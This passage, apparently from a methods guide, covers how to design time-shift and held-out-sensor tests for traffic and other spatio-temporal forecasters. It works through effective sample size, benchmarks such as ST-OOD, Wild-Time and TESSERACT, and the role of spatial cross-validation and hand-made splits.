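The 607,000 readings in PEMS08 are far from independent, so the average error is much less precise than it would be with that many independent readings. A traffic jam lasts for many five-minute steps, so a model that predicts it badly makes a long run of similar errors. The jam also spreads across neighbouring detectors, which then share the error. In addition, a new forecast starts every five minutes and covers the next hour, so consecutive forecasts share 11 of their 12 target readings.

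Martin and colleagues measured autocorrelation, the correlation between a series and its own earlier values. In the traffic datasets, the autocorrelation of the readings stayed strong over the three hours they examined, and it faded most slowly in the four PEMS flow datasets. A good model's errors should be less correlated than the readings, because the model has already predicted much of the regular pattern. But heatwaves, roadworks and school holidays can push errors in the same direction for days.

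It helps to average the error within each day and ask how much evidence the days hold. Let e₁ to eₙ be the average errors on n days, each with variance σ², and let ρₖ be the correlation between errors k days apart. The variance of the overall average ē is the sum of all the covariances between pairs of days, divided by n². There are n terms in which a day pairs with itself, and n − k pairs of days that lie k days apart, each of which counts twice. So

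Var(ē) = (σ²/n) · [1 + 2 Σₖ (1 − k/n) ρₖ], with k running from 1 to n − 1

When the days are independent, every ρₖ is zero and this is the familiar σ²/n. Otherwise the bracket shows how many times larger the variance is. Dividing n by it gives the effective sample size, the number of independent days that would give an equally precise average:

n_eff = n / [1 + 2 Σₖ (1 − k/n) ρₖ]

A simple pattern is for the correlation to shrink by the same factor each day, so that ρₖ = ρᵏ. For long windows the formula then reduces to

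n_eff ≈ n · (1 − ρ)/(1 + ρ)

As an invented example, suppose that errors on neighbouring days have a correlation of 0.6, and that a model's daily MAE averages 15 vehicles with a standard deviation of 3. Then (1 − 0.6)/(1 + 0.6) = 1/4, so each test window is equivalent to a quarter as many independent days.

| Test window | Days | Effective days | Standard error of the MAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| PEMS08 | 12 | 3 | 1.7 |
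| METR-LA | 24 | 6 | 1.2 |
| Ten weeks | 73 | 18 | 0.7 |
| One year | 365 | 91 | 0.3 |

The shortcut slightly underestimates the number of effective days in very short windows. The full formula gives 3.6 for the 12-day window, which makes little difference. With a standard error near 1.7, a measured MAE of 15 is compatible with a true MAE of about 12 to 18.

Spreading the test days out gives much more evidence per day. Under the same invented correlation, 12 days taken a month apart would count as almost exactly 12 independent days, because the correlation fades to almost nothing over a month. They would give about as much evidence as 48 consecutive days.

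The calculation requires a value for ρ, but a short window is too little data to estimate it reliably. A correlation estimated from 12 points has a standard error of roughly 0.3, so an estimate of 0.6 could easily come from a true value of 0.2. Designers should estimate ρ on a longer stretch of data.

To compare two models, a designer should apply the formula to the daily differences between their errors. The same days are usually hard for both models, so the differences vary less than the errors. A short window is therefore sometimes enough to rank two models correctly, even when it is too short to estimate either model's error well. The ranking applies only to the conditions in that window.

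### The dates in ST-OOD

Wang and colleagues built ST-OOD to lengthen the time gap. All six datasets are split like the Chicago taxi data, with an ID test in the training year (A) and an OOD test on the same calendar dates in the next year (A+1).

| Data | Year A → A+1 | Test dates | Days | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chicago bicycle hire | 2019 → 2020 | 20 October–31 December | 73 | 1 hour |
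| Chicago taxis | 2013 → 2014 | 20 October–31 December | 73 | 1 hour |
| New York helpline calls | 2019 → 2020 | 20 October–31 December | 73 | 1 hour |
| Zurich pedestrians | 2019 → 2020 | 20 October–31 December | 73 | 1 hour |
| New York traffic speed | 2019 → 2020 | 13–31 May | 19 | 5 minutes |
| California traffic flow | 2016 → 2017 | 19–31 August | 13 | 5 minutes |

Wang and colleagues split the data 60:20:20, so the training spans they list must include the validation days. For the hourly datasets, the listed span runs from 1 January to 19 October, which is 80% of a year. The actual training data would then end around 7 August, about ten weeks before the ID test and a little over 14 months before the OOD test.

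Using the same dates in both years keeps season out of the comparison. If the ID test covered November and the OOD test covered the following June, a rise in error could come from seven months of change in the city or from the difference in season. When both tests run from 20 October to 31 December, they have the same hours of daylight and the same run-up to Christmas, so season alone cannot explain a difference between them.

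ST-OOD does less well by the standard its designers apply to others. The time gap has grown to a year, but the California window lasts 13 days, only one day more than the PEMS08 test set it derives from. This is easy to miss when comparing the number of time steps, because the California window has 3,744 and the taxi window has 1,752, although the taxi window lasts more than five times as long.

Each dataset also has only one later year, so nobody can separate the effect of a model's age from whatever was unusual about that year. Four of the six datasets run from 2019 to 2020, so their shift is largely the pandemic. Wang and colleagues attribute changes in the Zurich and New York data to it, and cite a 28% fall in helpline requests. These datasets can show whether a forecaster trained in 2019 still works during a pandemic, which is useful, but not whether forecasters generally still work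 a year later. Only the Chicago taxi and California flow datasets test an ordinary year, and neither shows how typical that year was.

Anyone who wants to rebuild the benchmark also needs to settle some contradictions between its summary table and its text:

| Data | Summary table | Text |
|---|---|---|
| Chicago bicycle hire | 2019 and 2020, 609 stations | 2013 and 2014, 585 stations |
| New York speed | 139 sensors | 135 sensors |
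| California flow | Tests in 2017 and 2018 | Data from 2016 and 2017 |
| Zurich pedestrians | Tests end on 31 December | Data end on 1 December 2020 |

Some of these discrepancies change what the benchmark measures. If the text is right about the bicycles, three datasets cross into the pandemic instead of four. If it is right about Zurich, the 2020 test lasts 43 days and no longer matches the 2019 test. For California, 2016 and 2017 are used here because they fit the pattern of the other datasets. The benchmark's released data files would be more reliable than either version.

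### Later years for the PEMS datasets

In *Robust Traffic Forecasting against Spatial Shift over Years*, Wang and colleagues extended four standard PEMS datasets with readings from the same sensors on the same calendar dates in the following year. They also tested on New York traffic speeds from three later years.

| Benchmark | Training and validation | Test dates | Days | Later years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
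| PEMS03 | 1 September–12 November 2018 | 13–30 November | 18 | 2019 |
| PEMS04 | 1 January–16 February 2018 | 17–28 February | 12 | 2019 |
| PEMS07 | 1 May–6 August 2017 | 7–31 August | 25 | 2018 |
| PEMS08 | 1 July–19 August 2016 | 20–31 August | 12 | 2017 |
| New York speed | 1 March–12 May 2019 | 13 May–31 August | 111 | 2020, 2021, 2022 |

This design has an advantage over ST-OOD because none of the PEMS datasets extends into the pandemic. Researchers can also compare a new result with years of published results on the original test sets. But the test windows remain as short as before, and two last only 12 days.

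In windows this short, conditions can still differ when the calendar dates match. Thanksgiving fell on 22 November in 2018 and on 28 November in 2019, so both PEMS03 tests include the holiday. But the Sunday after it, when many people drive home, falls inside the 2018 window and one day after the 2019 window ends. PEMS08 has four weekend days in its 2016 test and three in its 2017 test. Over a whole year, such differences would mostly cancel out. In a short test, a designer can align the weekdays by moving the later window by a day or two, and should list the holidays in each window.

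Some of the dates here are also doubtful. The PEMS07 dates add up to 123 days, but Martin and colleagues count only 98 days in the standard dataset, exactly the span from 1 May to 6 August that Wang and colleagues assign to training and validation. The New York window ends on 31 August in this paper and on 31 May in ST-OOD, yet several models have identical errors for 2020 in both. Both papers therefore probably used the same 19 days in May, and the 111 days in the table are probably a mistake.

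A one-year gap can produce very different amounts of shift in different datasets. The MAE of Graph WaveNet, a widely used forecasting model that learns links between sensors, was 12% higher in the later year on PEMS03 (16.14 against 14.37) and 140% higher on PEMS08 (34.86 against 14.55). A benchmark with only one of these datasets would give a misleading idea of how quickly traffic models go out of date.

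The New York data give the best view of what happens after the first year. These are the MAEs of three models, all trained on 2019 data:

| Model | 2019 | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graph WaveNet | 4.77 | 6.79 | 7.41 | 5.99 |
| MTGNN | 4.72 | 6.54 | 8.15 | 6.67 |
| STAEformer | 4.70 | 6.15 | 7.16 | 6.02 |

The errors rose until 2021 and then fell in 2022, even though the models were a year older, probably because traffic had moved back towards its pre-pandemic pattern. Someone with only the 2020 and 2021 results might have concluded that errors grow steadily with age. But the May windows were about 19 days long, so a few unusual days could also explain part of the change.

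### Rolling the start date

The remedy that takes the least computation is to test one trained model in several windows and plot its error against the time since training, which needs no further training. It does need more data, all with known outcomes, so the designer must either wait for new data or train on older data. A benchmark that tests five years ahead must train on data at least five years old.

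One such plot still cannot separate a model's age from the peculiarities of each year. Moving the start date can. In this invented table, each row is a model trained on data up to the end of one year, and each entry is its MAE in a later year:

| Trained up to the end of | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 15 | 17 | 19 | 27 |
| 2020 | | 15 | 17 | 25 |
| 2021 | | | 15 | 23 |
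| 2022 | | | | 21 |

The 2023 column shows that every model did badly that year, including one trained on data up to the previous December. The top row alone would suggest instead that a model suddenly fails in its fourth year. Each additional year of age lowers the score by 2, and all four models lose a further 6 in 2023. Retraining would recover the losses from age, but even yearly retraining would have left most of the 2023 drop in place.

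*Wild-Time* (Yao, Choi and colleagues, 2022) includes both kinds of test. The benchmark has five datasets, spanning 7 to 84 years, and six prediction tasks, such as predicting a news article's section from its headline. In the fixed evaluation, called Eval-Fix, a model trains on all the data up to one date and is tested on later periods. The benchmark reports the model's average and worst scores across those periods.

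In the streaming evaluation, called Eval-Stream, the model updates at each period and faces the next K periods every time. With R_ij for the score in period j of the model updated at period i, and S for the number of starting points, the two summaries are

Avg = (1/(S·K)) Σᵢ Σⱼ R_ij  Worst = (1/S) Σᵢ (worst R_ij), with j running from i + 1 to i + K

With K = 2, the starting points in the invented table are 2019, 2020 and 2021. The streaming average is (15 + 17 + 15 + 17 + 15 + 23)/6 = 17, and the streaming worst score is (17 + 17 + 23)/3 = 19. The fixed evaluation from 2019 gives an average of 19.5 and a worst score of 27. The streaming scores suit a city that retrains its forecaster every year, and the fixed scores suit one that never retrains it.

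Accuracy in the worst period can be well below the average. One Wild-Time task is classifying pupils in school yearbook portraits as male or female. A model with ordinary training reached 98% on held-out portraits from its training decades, 79.5% on average in later years and 63% in the worst year. It did better on portraits from the early 1990s than on those from the early 1980s, so here too accuracy did not decline steadily as the time gap grew.

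Streaming evaluation takes more computation than fixed evaluation. For the yearbook task, Yao and colleagues used 3,000 training updates in the fixed evaluation and 100 per year in the streaming one. With 84 years of portraits and tests ten years ahead, there are 74 starting points, or 7,400 updates. The increase is modest because each model continues from the previous one, whereas training from scratch at every starting point would take 74 full runs. The designers limited the tests to ten years ahead partly to keep the evaluation from running too long.

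The fixed evaluation is simpler, and other researchers have adopted it. *Drift-Resilient TabPFN* (2024), for example, applies it to tabular data that changes over time. However, the fixed evaluation depends heavily on the split date, and Wild-Time used an unusual method to choose its dates. It tried a range of dates that put between 40% and 80% of the data before the split, trained a model for each, and kept the date with the largest difference between ID and OOD accuracy. It also included a dataset only if performance dropped substantially and gradually over time.

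Wild-Time therefore has the same limitation as the text benchmark that Yuan and colleagues built from the datasets on which their model performed worst, and its average performance drop of about 20% does not represent the usual effect of time. Choosing the split date that gives the largest difference adds further bias, because the largest of many differences is partly due to chance. A designer who wants to estimate the usual effect of time should fix the split date before training any models, or report results for every candidate date.

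A later period may also be harder for reasons unrelated to the passage of time. Yao and colleagues checked for this by training on data from all years together and testing on the later years again. Average accuracy on the yearbook task rose from 82% to 95%, which suggests that the later portraits are not difficult in themselves. On the hospital readmission task it fell from 61% to 57%, so the later cases may be harder in themselves. The later test sets contain every example from those years, and in describing the check, Yao and colleagues do not mention removing the examples already in the mixed training data. The gains on the other tasks may therefore be somewhat too large.

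### A score summarised over time

Malware researchers especially need long tests because attackers keep changing their programs. For *TESSERACT*, Kan, McFadden and colleagues (2024) collected 259,230 Android apps from January 2014 to December 2018, about 10% of them malicious. They trained classifiers on the apps from 2014 and tested them month by month on apps from the next four years.

"TESSERACT: Eliminating Experimental Bias in Malware Classification across Space and Time" sets three rules for testing malware classifiers over time. All training apps must be older than all test apps. Within each test period, harmless and malicious apps must come from the same dates, since a classifier might otherwise learn to tell old apps from new ones. The share of malicious apps in the test must match the share in the real world. Each month of the test also needs enough apps to give a meaningful score,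 and nearly every month in the paper's dataset has more than 1,000.

Kan and colleagues measured Drebin, a well-known classifier of malicious apps, by its F1 score, which combines the share of malicious apps that the classifier catches with the share of its alarms that are correct, and runs from 0 to 1. Drebin scored 0.85 when they mixed all five years in ten-fold cross-validation, but 0.47 when they trained it on 2014 and tested it on the later years. Part of that difference may come from the amount of training data rather than the order of dates, since cross-validation trains on nine-tenths of five years of apps and the dated test trains on one year.

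Covering a long span takes a lot of computing time in this field. Kan and colleagues drew their apps from an archive of more than 22 million. They estimated that extracting Drebin's features from all of them would take their machines close to three years, so they used a sample from five years instead.

Forty-eight monthly scores are hard to compare between classifiers, so the original *TESSERACT* (2018) introduced a summary called Area Under Time, or AUT. It joins the scores with straight lines and takes the average height of the resulting curve. If f(k) is the score in period k and there are N periods,

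AUT(f, N) = (1/(N − 1)) Σₖ [f(k) + f(k + 1)]/2, with k running from 1 to N − 1

Suppose classifier A has F1 scores of 0.8, 0.7, 0.5 and 0.4 in four successive months. Its AUT is (0.75 + 0.60 + 0.45)/3 = 0.60. Classifier B scores 0.6 every month, so its AUT is also 0.60. Over the first two months alone, A's AUT is 0.75 and B's is still 0.60. A team that retrains every two months should therefore choose A, but a team that rarely retrains should choose B, because its performance is steady while A's is getting worse. A paper that reports an AUT should also give the number of periods it covers, and preferably the monthly curve.

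## Choosing which nodes or sites to hold out

A later test window normally covers the same places as the training data. All 207 detectors in METR-LA appear on both sides of the date split, so the score measures how well a model forecasts the future at detectors it was trained on. But sensor networks grow. The Californian traffic flow dataset PEMSD3-Stream contains 655 stations in 2011 and 871 in 2017, according to *Generalizable Spatio-Temporal Forecasting Beyond the Closed-World Setting* (Guo, Cheng and colleagues, 2026). At least 216 of the 2017 stations would therefore be missing from the training data of a forecaster trained on 2011.

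To test for this, a designer hides some sensors, hospitals or cities from training entirely. Time and place can then vary separately, as in these invented MAEs:

| | Days from the training period | Days from a later year |
|---|---|---|
| Sensors used in training | 15 | 18 |
| Held-out sensors | 20 | 26 |

Changing only the time adds 3 to the error and changing only the place adds 5, but changing both adds 11. A reader who saw only the combined error of 26 could not tell which change caused the increase.

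"New node" can mean a newly installed sensor or a location with no sensor. A new sensor has no training data but supplies recent readings when the model makes a forecast, while at a location without a sensor the model must rely on the neighbours. Tests also differ in how much recent data they provide. *Learning with Calibration* (Chen and Liang, 2025) gives the model each sensor's last 12 readings, which cover three hours in its San Diego data. Guo and colleagues' model, VaryST, uses the last 2,016 five-minute readings, so its traffic scores apply to stations with a week of history.

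### Why a learned embedding fails on a new node

Training fits a node embedding, which is a row of numbers, for each sensor in the training data, so a new sensor has none. Some models also use these embeddings to learn which sensors influence each other, so they have no learned links for the new sensor either.

Developers have several workarounds:

- *Fit a new row.* *Graph Deep Learning for Time Series Forecasting* describes freezing the shared weights and fitting only the new embeddings, which can be kept close to those from the original training. This requires data from the new sensor, so it does not work on the day of installation.
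- *Compute the row.* *TopoST* generates it from the sensor's position in the local network, and VaryST generates it from the sensor's own recent readings.
- *Correct the forecast.* Chen and Liang's method, ST-TTC, leaves the forecaster unchanged and learns small corrections for each sensor, adjusting the size and timing of its regular cycles. It learns from earlier forecasts whose outcomes have since arrived.

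These workarounds use different information. If one model gets a week of readings from a new sensor and another gets only its map position, their scores partly reflect that difference in data. The benchmark's rules should state what information about a new node models may use and whether they may update their weights.

### The STONE recipe

A common way to test new nodes comes from STONE, a forecasting model designed for changes in both time and place. It uses an embedding whose length stays the same when nodes are added. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Kill both Spatial and Temporal shifts with one STONE*, tested it on San Diego and San Francisco Bay Area traffic:

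1. Choose the training sensors and hide the others.
2. Train on January to August 2019.
3. Change the network by removing 5% of the sensors and adding 5%, 10% or 15% new ones.
4. Validate on the changed network in September and October 2019.
5. Test on the changed network in November and December 2020.

If the training network has 600 sensors, removing 5% (30) and adding 15% (90) gives a test network of 660 sensors, of which 13.6% are new. Removing sensors matters because a graph model's forecast for one sensor may depend on readings from a removed neighbour.

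The test window lasts 61 days and starts a year after validation ends, so it avoids the short gaps and windows of the standard PEMS tests. However, the year, the season and the set of sensors change together. The training data contain no November or December, and the test falls during the pandemic. A designer could separate these effects by also testing on the original sensors in November and December of both 2019 and 2020. The San Diego data cover both years, so this would require no new data.

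Later papers changed the recipe in different ways:

| Test | Sensors removed | Sensors added, relative to training | Where the new sensors come from |
|---|---|---|---|
| STONE | 5% | 5%, 10% or 15% | Hidden from training |
| STOP | 10% | 30% | Hidden from training |
| ST-TTC | 10% | 10%, 15% or 20% | Hidden from training |
| VaryST | None specified | 9% in 2012, rising to 33% in 2017 | Installed in later years |

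Chen and Liang kept STONE's dates for San Diego. *Robust Spatio-Temporal Centralized Interaction for OOD Learning* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2025) presents STOP, which limits direct exchanges between sensors, since these can fail when the network changes. Ma and colleagues report STOP's largest gain over competing models separately for generalisation (17.01%) and new nodes (18.44%).

Guo and colleagues trained and validated VaryST on 2011 data alone, then tested it on each year from 2012 to 2017 as the network grew. This is the most realistic of the four designs because the highway authority chose where the new stations went, whereas hidden sensors are picked at random. The weakness is again the short window, since each year's data cover 10 July to 31 August and the last 20% of that span is only about 11 days.

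Guo and colleagues also tested models on networks they weren't trained on, so every sensor was new. VaryST's MAE on PEMS04 was 17.56 when it was trained on that network and 18.51 when it was trained on PEMS03. For STD-PLM, a forecaster built on a pretrained language model, the error rose from 18.15 to 30.90. Training on the target network is a useful control because it shows how hard that network is to forecast without a change of place. But all four networks record highway traffic in California, so the test is weak evidence about how the models would perform in another country.

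### Validation needs its own nodes

If the same new sensors appear in both validation and test, developers have already used them to choose the model. *DRIK* (Yang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) found this problem in research on kriging, which estimates values at unmeasured places from measurements nearby. Researchers usually split both sensors and time into training and test parts, forming a 2×2 grid with no validation part, so they stop training when the test error is lowest. Some add a validation period but use the test sensors in it, so information about those sensors still leaks into model selection.

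Yang and colleagues use a 3×3 grid instead:

| | Training period | Validation period | Test period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training sensors | Fit the model | Inputs | Inputs |
| Validation sensors | Unused | Choose the model | Unused |
| Test sensors | Unused | Unused | Final score |

The model still receives readings from the training sensors during validation and testing, since a working system would have them. Yang and colleagues found that models often ranked differently on validation sensors than on test sensors. A designer can use the same grid for forecasting, although it leaves fewer sensors for training.

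### A hidden sensor and a hidden district

Suppose a highway has 200 detectors in a row and a designer hides 20 of them. If the 20 are chosen at random, a typical hidden detector has about an 81% chance that both neighbours are visible and about a 1% chance that neither is. If the 20 are consecutive, only the two at the ends have a visible neighbour. Both designs hide 10% of the detectors, but the random one tests interpolation (filling gaps between known points), while the consecutive one comes closer to testing extrapolation.

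How easy interpolation is depends on what the sensors measure. Yang and colleagues hid a random quarter of the sensors in several datasets and estimated their readings from the rest. These are the MAEs of three methods:

| Method | Los Angeles speeds | Bay Area speeds | Air quality (437 stations) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of the known sensors | 8.27 | 5.00 | 39.72 |
| Nearest known sensors | 7.99 | 5.68 | 18.38 |
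| IGNNK, a graph neural network | 5.80 | 3.45 | 16.32 |

Using the nearest stations cuts the error by more than half for air quality but barely helps for road speeds. In the Bay Area it is worse than a plain average, probably because neighbouring detectors can be on opposite carriageways. The graph network does much better on both road datasets, so the visible sensors contain information that a suitable model can use.

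Hiding more sensors at random also makes the task only slightly harder. On the Los Angeles data, tripling the share of hidden sensors from 12.5% to 37.5% raised the MAE of Yang and colleagues' own model by 10%, from 5.22 to 5.76.

*Spatial-temporal Forecasting for Regions without Observations* (2024) sets the harder task of forecasting a whole region that has no readings. The model gets past readings from an adjacent region and features of every location in both regions, such as the road network. *Generalising Traffic Forecasting to Regions without Traffic Observations* (2025) points out that kriging models struggle with large continuous regions that have no sensors. The region's position matters too, because a region surrounded by known sensors should usually be easier to forecast than one at the edge of the map.

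A new road draws traffic away from old ones, which changes the relationships between readings at existing sensors. Holding out an existing sensor doesn't reproduce this effect, because the traffic at its neighbours stays the same. Testing for it requires records from before and after a real road opening.

### Evidence from ecological maps

Ecologists face the same choice when they map forests or disease risk from scattered field measurements. They usually set aside random test points, which is reasonable because, as *Spatial validation reveals poor predictive performance of large-scale ecological mapping models* explains, randomly chosen map squares resemble the unsampled squares that make up most of the map. But nearby squares tend to be alike (spatial autocorrelation), so a random test square may have a near-copy in the training data. Spatial cross-validation avoids this by keeping test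 areas apart from training areas.

*Drone-based geospatial prediction modeling identifies Fasciola hepatica infection risk* compares the two methods on models that predict where people or sheep in the Peruvian highlands are at risk of infection with a liver parasite. The table shows the results for human risk with predictors chosen from the literature. Sensitivity is the share of risky places that the model correctly identifies, and specificity is the share of safe places that it correctly classifies as safe.

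| Model | Measure | Standard cross-validation | Spatial cross-validation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | Accuracy | 89% | 73% |
| | Sensitivity | 99% | 99% |
| | Specificity | 88% | 72% |
| XGBoost | Accuracy | 87% | 69% |
| | Sensitivity | 54% | 99% |
| | Specificity | 88% | 68% |

Both methods combine many decision trees. Accuracy fell by 7 to 26 points in all eight of the paper's comparisons, while sensitivity never fell. The models therefore lost accuracy by marking too many safe places as risky. The comparisons cover one site in one year, so the size of the drop may not carry over to other maps, let alone to traffic.

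The distance between training and test areas should depend on how far similarity between sites extends. *Global patterns of vascular plant alpha diversity* divides the globe into 84 square blocks, each 2,320 km wide, because its predictors stay correlated over that distance on average. *LiDAR-based reference aboveground biomass maps for tropical forests* tests on one location at a time and removes only the training data within 100 metres of it.

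The designer of a traffic benchmark could plot the correlation between forecast errors at two detectors against the road distance between them, and set the buffer to the distance at which the correlation fades. If it fades after 3 km and the detectors are 500 metres apart, the buffer removes about six detectors on each side of the test detector.

Blocks and buffers can also make a test too pessimistic. A city estimating traffic between its existing detectors needs the random test, because the locations it wants to estimate have known neighbours. It needs the held-out district when it wants forecasts for a suburb with no detectors.

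### Separate scores for old and new nodes

An overall error is a weighted average. If a share w of the test nodes is new, then

overall error = w · (error on new nodes) + (1 − w) · (error on old nodes)

Suppose 10% of the nodes are new and have an error of 30, while the rest have an error of 15. The overall error is 0.1 × 30 + 0.9 × 15 = 16.5, which is 10% higher than the error on the old nodes, although the error on new nodes is twice as high.

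Chen and Liang report new sensors separately in their tests of STONE. The last column of this table is calculated from their figures, assuming that every sensor counts equally and that the 10% they removed came from the training sensors:

| New sensors added | MAE, all sensors | MAE, new sensors | MAE, old sensors (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 30.18 | 32.79 | 29.9 |
| 15% | 28.45 | 33.20 | 27.7 |
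| 20% | 28.86 | 31.46 | 28.3 |

STONE did 10% to 20% worse on new sensors than on old ones, a much smaller gap than in the invented example. The comparison also depends on the measure. With 15% new sensors added, MAPE was 29.8% on new sensors and 36.0% on all sensors, so by that measure the new ones were easier to predict.

The VaryST test on the growing network gives only one average per year. Its MAE rose 8%, from 10.64 in 2011 to 11.51 in 2017. Every station may have become slightly harder to forecast, or the newer stations may be much harder to forecast than the original ones. If the error on the original 655 stations had stayed at 10.64, the 216 newer ones would need an average error of about 14.1, a third higher, to produce the 2017 average. Guo and colleagues could distinguish these cases by splitting the existing results by station.

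### Several random draws

Adding more new sensors did not steadily raise the error in Chen and Liang's tests. The overall MAE was highest with 10% added, and the new-sensor MAE was highest with 15%. Which sensors are drawn probably matters as much as how many. The new-sensor scores also varied more between repeated runs, with a standard deviation of 2.77 with 10% added, compared with 1.19 for all sensors.

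The number of held-out sensors explains part of this. If the MAE varies between sensors with a standard deviation of 12 vehicles, the average over 70 random sensors has a standard error of 12/√70, about 1.4. A tenth of the 170 sensors in PEMS08 is only 17, which gives a standard error of about 2.9. Errors at neighbouring sensors are correlated, so the true uncertainty is probably larger.

The remedy is to draw the held-out set several times and report the spread of the results. *A Sparsity Analysis of Traffic Forecasting Architectures* (2026) uses three independent draws in a related test that switches off sensors at random, with published seeds so that anyone can reproduce them. Three draws give only a rough idea of the spread, and ten would be better if there is enough compute. Every model should be tested on the same draws, because otherwise one may get an easier set of sensors. For whole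 districts, the equivalent is to hold out each district in turn.

### When there are few sites

Some datasets have too few units for repeated draws to help much. In Camelyon17, the WILDS tissue-image benchmark, every test image comes from the same hospital. More images would make the estimate for that hospital more precise without showing how much hospitals differ.

If a designer holds out each of five hospitals in turn and gets accuracies of 94%, 91%, 88%, 83% and 72%, the mean is 85.6% and the standard deviation between hospitals is 8.6 points. Always holding out the same hospital could have produced any of these five accuracies, depending on which hospital the designer chose. Real gaps can be wider, as Fomin's results for held-out prompt datasets showed.

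If a benchmark has five hospitals, holding out each one in turn gives only five results, and the training sets overlap. A designer with so few sites should report every site's score, not just the mean, and should avoid claims about hospitals in general.

### Sensors that drop out of the data

The list of sensors from which a designer chooses the held-out set may already exclude the places that changed most. Wang and colleagues kept the same sensors in both years when they made later-year versions of the PEMS datasets. This allows a clean comparison over time, but it excludes any detector that disappeared when a junction was rebuilt. Requiring complete records in both years would also exclude detectors that failed during long roadworks.

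Suppose a city has 200 detectors and rebuilds the roads around 20 of them. A model's MAE was 15 in the first year. In the second year it is 17 at the 180 surviving detectors and would have been 35 at the other 20. If the benchmark includes only the surviving detectors, the measured rise is 2, while the rise across the whole city is 3.8. This difference may be much smaller on highways, where detectors can stay in place for years, but nobody can check without knowing which detectors the designer left out. A benchmark should list the excluded detectors, with their locations and the reason for each exclusion.

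Even when a benchmark keeps every station that exists in a given year, as PEMSD3-Stream does, scoring can still leave some of them out. Guo and colleagues treat a flow of zero as a missing reading and exclude it from the score. A closed road also has a flow of zero, so its stations would drop out of the score during the closure. A designer could tell a closed road from a broken detector by checking the zeros against the city's road closure records.

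## Adjusting a split by hand

Manual adjustment means using judgement to choose a benchmark's hours, thresholds, categories, filters or whole datasets, sometimes after seeing how models score. For example, a designer might leave out detectors that failed during roadworks, define night as midnight to seven, count a photograph as clear enough if 70% of people agree on its label, or decide that four datasets are enough to compare two models.

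A split can follow a precise rule and still be hand-tuned. Anyone can rebuild a split from "train on 8:00–16:00, test on 0:00–7:00" without knowing why those hours matter. Wang and colleagues object to such hand-made tests, including those for STONE and for CauSTG, a forecaster built around weights that stay stable when conditions change. ST-OOD also depends on judgement, for example in its choice of six datasets and its 500-metre limit for linking two sensors. Such choices are unavoidable, so it is more useful to ask whether a choice matches something users will meet, and whether the designer made it with the scores in view.

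### Why designers do it

Real-world shifts usually change several things at once, and a designer may have no dataset that contains the change of interest. *Forecasting the Past* (2026), which tests a method for detecting unfamiliar driving scenes, uses one dataset with a natural shift and one with a shift made by hand. In the first, the test scenes come from cities absent from training (Ann Arbor and Tel Aviv) and add rain, sleet and snow. In the second, the researchers created a shift in how vehicles move by removing certain manoeuvres from the training data and testing on them. The natural shift is more realistic but changes city and weather together, while the artificial one changes mainly the manoeuvres.

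Re-splitting one dataset also helps to isolate a cause because the recordings stay the same. However, something else can still change along with the chosen property, as in the BackgroundAgents split by Navarro and colleagues.

Researchers can also repair a benchmark by hand. *FindMeIfYouCan* (Montoya, Gomez-Villa et al., 2025) examined a standard test of whether object detectors notice unfamiliar objects. The test counts every detection in its OOD pictures as a mistake, on the assumption that the pictures contain none of the training classes. But many of them contained people or dining tables, which are training classes, so a detector that correctly found a person was penalized.

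Montoya and colleagues used a script to remove pictures labelled as containing a training class, then looked through the rest one by one. They also sorted the pictures into near and far groups by similarity to the training classes. A fox counts as near because it is similar to "dog", and a laptop because it is similar to "television". Detectors found the near objects more easily than the far ones, but more often mistook the near ones for a known class. Others might draw the line between near and far elsewhere, but they can see where Montoya and colleagues drew it because the published files list the ID of every picture in each group.

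### Training by day and testing by night

Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *ComS2T*, present a forecaster that keeps some of its weights fixed and adjusts the others to new data. To test it under a shift in time, they divided their data as follows:

| Data | Training | Validation | Adaptation | Test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (METR-LA and a second dataset, SIP) | 8:00–16:00 every day | 16:00–24:00 | 0:00–1:00 | 1:00–7:00 |
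| Air quality and temperature in 184 Chinese cities | January–June | July–August | September | October–December |

Zhou and colleagues chose the hours because traffic follows very different patterns in the two halves of the day. The shift is large, but it is hard to see who would deploy a daytime model at night with no night data. Loop detectors record around the clock, so an agency that has collected one working day of readings will have a night's readings by the next morning. Zhou and colleagues had the night readings in the same files and set them aside. The split would suit a city that relies on surveyors who count vehicles during working hours, but the METR-LA data comes from loop detectors.

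The split by month is easier to defend because a sensor network that started in January has only half a year of data for forecasting its first autumn.

The test also isn't quite a test without night data, because ComS2T updates itself on readings from 0:00 to 1:00. Zhou and colleagues ran a version without this update, which shows how much it matters. These are the MAEs:

| Test data | ComS2T | ComS2T without the update | Best of eight competitors |
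|---|---|---|---|
| SIP, night | 41.12 | 45.12 | 43.47 |
| METR-LA, night | 4.38 | 4.83 | 5.53 |
| Air quality, autumn | 35.32 | 35.14 | 36.73 |
| Temperature, autumn | 6.82 | 7.27 | 6.87 |

On SIP, ComS2T without the update does worse than seven of the eight competitors, so its lead depends on that first hour. On METR-LA, the update accounts for 0.45 of its 1.15 lead. Zhou and colleagues note that some competitors, including CauSTG, have no way to adapt to new data. The night test therefore largely measures how well a model learns from a small sample of the new conditions. That ability is useful, but a reader who sees only the 20.7% improvement on METR-LA might conclude that the model had learned about night traffic from daytime data.

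The comparison doesn't include errors for familiar hours on unseen days. Without that control, nobody can tell how much of Graph WaveNet's MAE of 6.16 on METR-LA at night comes from the change of hours. The largest gains also came from the night split, which is the least realistic. ComS2T beat the best competitor by 5.4% and 20.7% at night, and by 3.8% and 0.7% in the autumn tests. This is weak evidence that the split explains the difference, because there are only two datasets of each kind and traffic may leave more room for improvement than temperature.

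Zhou and colleagues also made spatial shifts by hand. They hid some nodes during training and restored them for the test, giving each the links of the most similar existing node. In a separate test, they removed nodes that had been present in training. Both changes happen in practice, because agencies install new detectors and existing ones fail. On METR-LA, most models did worse with removed nodes than with restored ones. Graph WaveNet, for example, had an MAE of 7.64 with removed nodes and 5.52 with restored ones.

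Success on artificial shifts may not carry over to natural ones. When Wang and colleagues ran OOD forecasters from earlier studies, including those developed on hand-made shifts, on their own later-year tests, the results were inconsistent, and in many cases the forecasters did worse than STID, which has no special provision for shifts. Wang and colleagues attributed the cases of better generalisation to underfitting, since those models had learned less from the training data and so also did worse on the ID test. Most of the later-year tests fall in the pandemic, so they are not neutral tests either, but a method meant to handle shifts in general should cope with a real one.

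### Changing which answers are common

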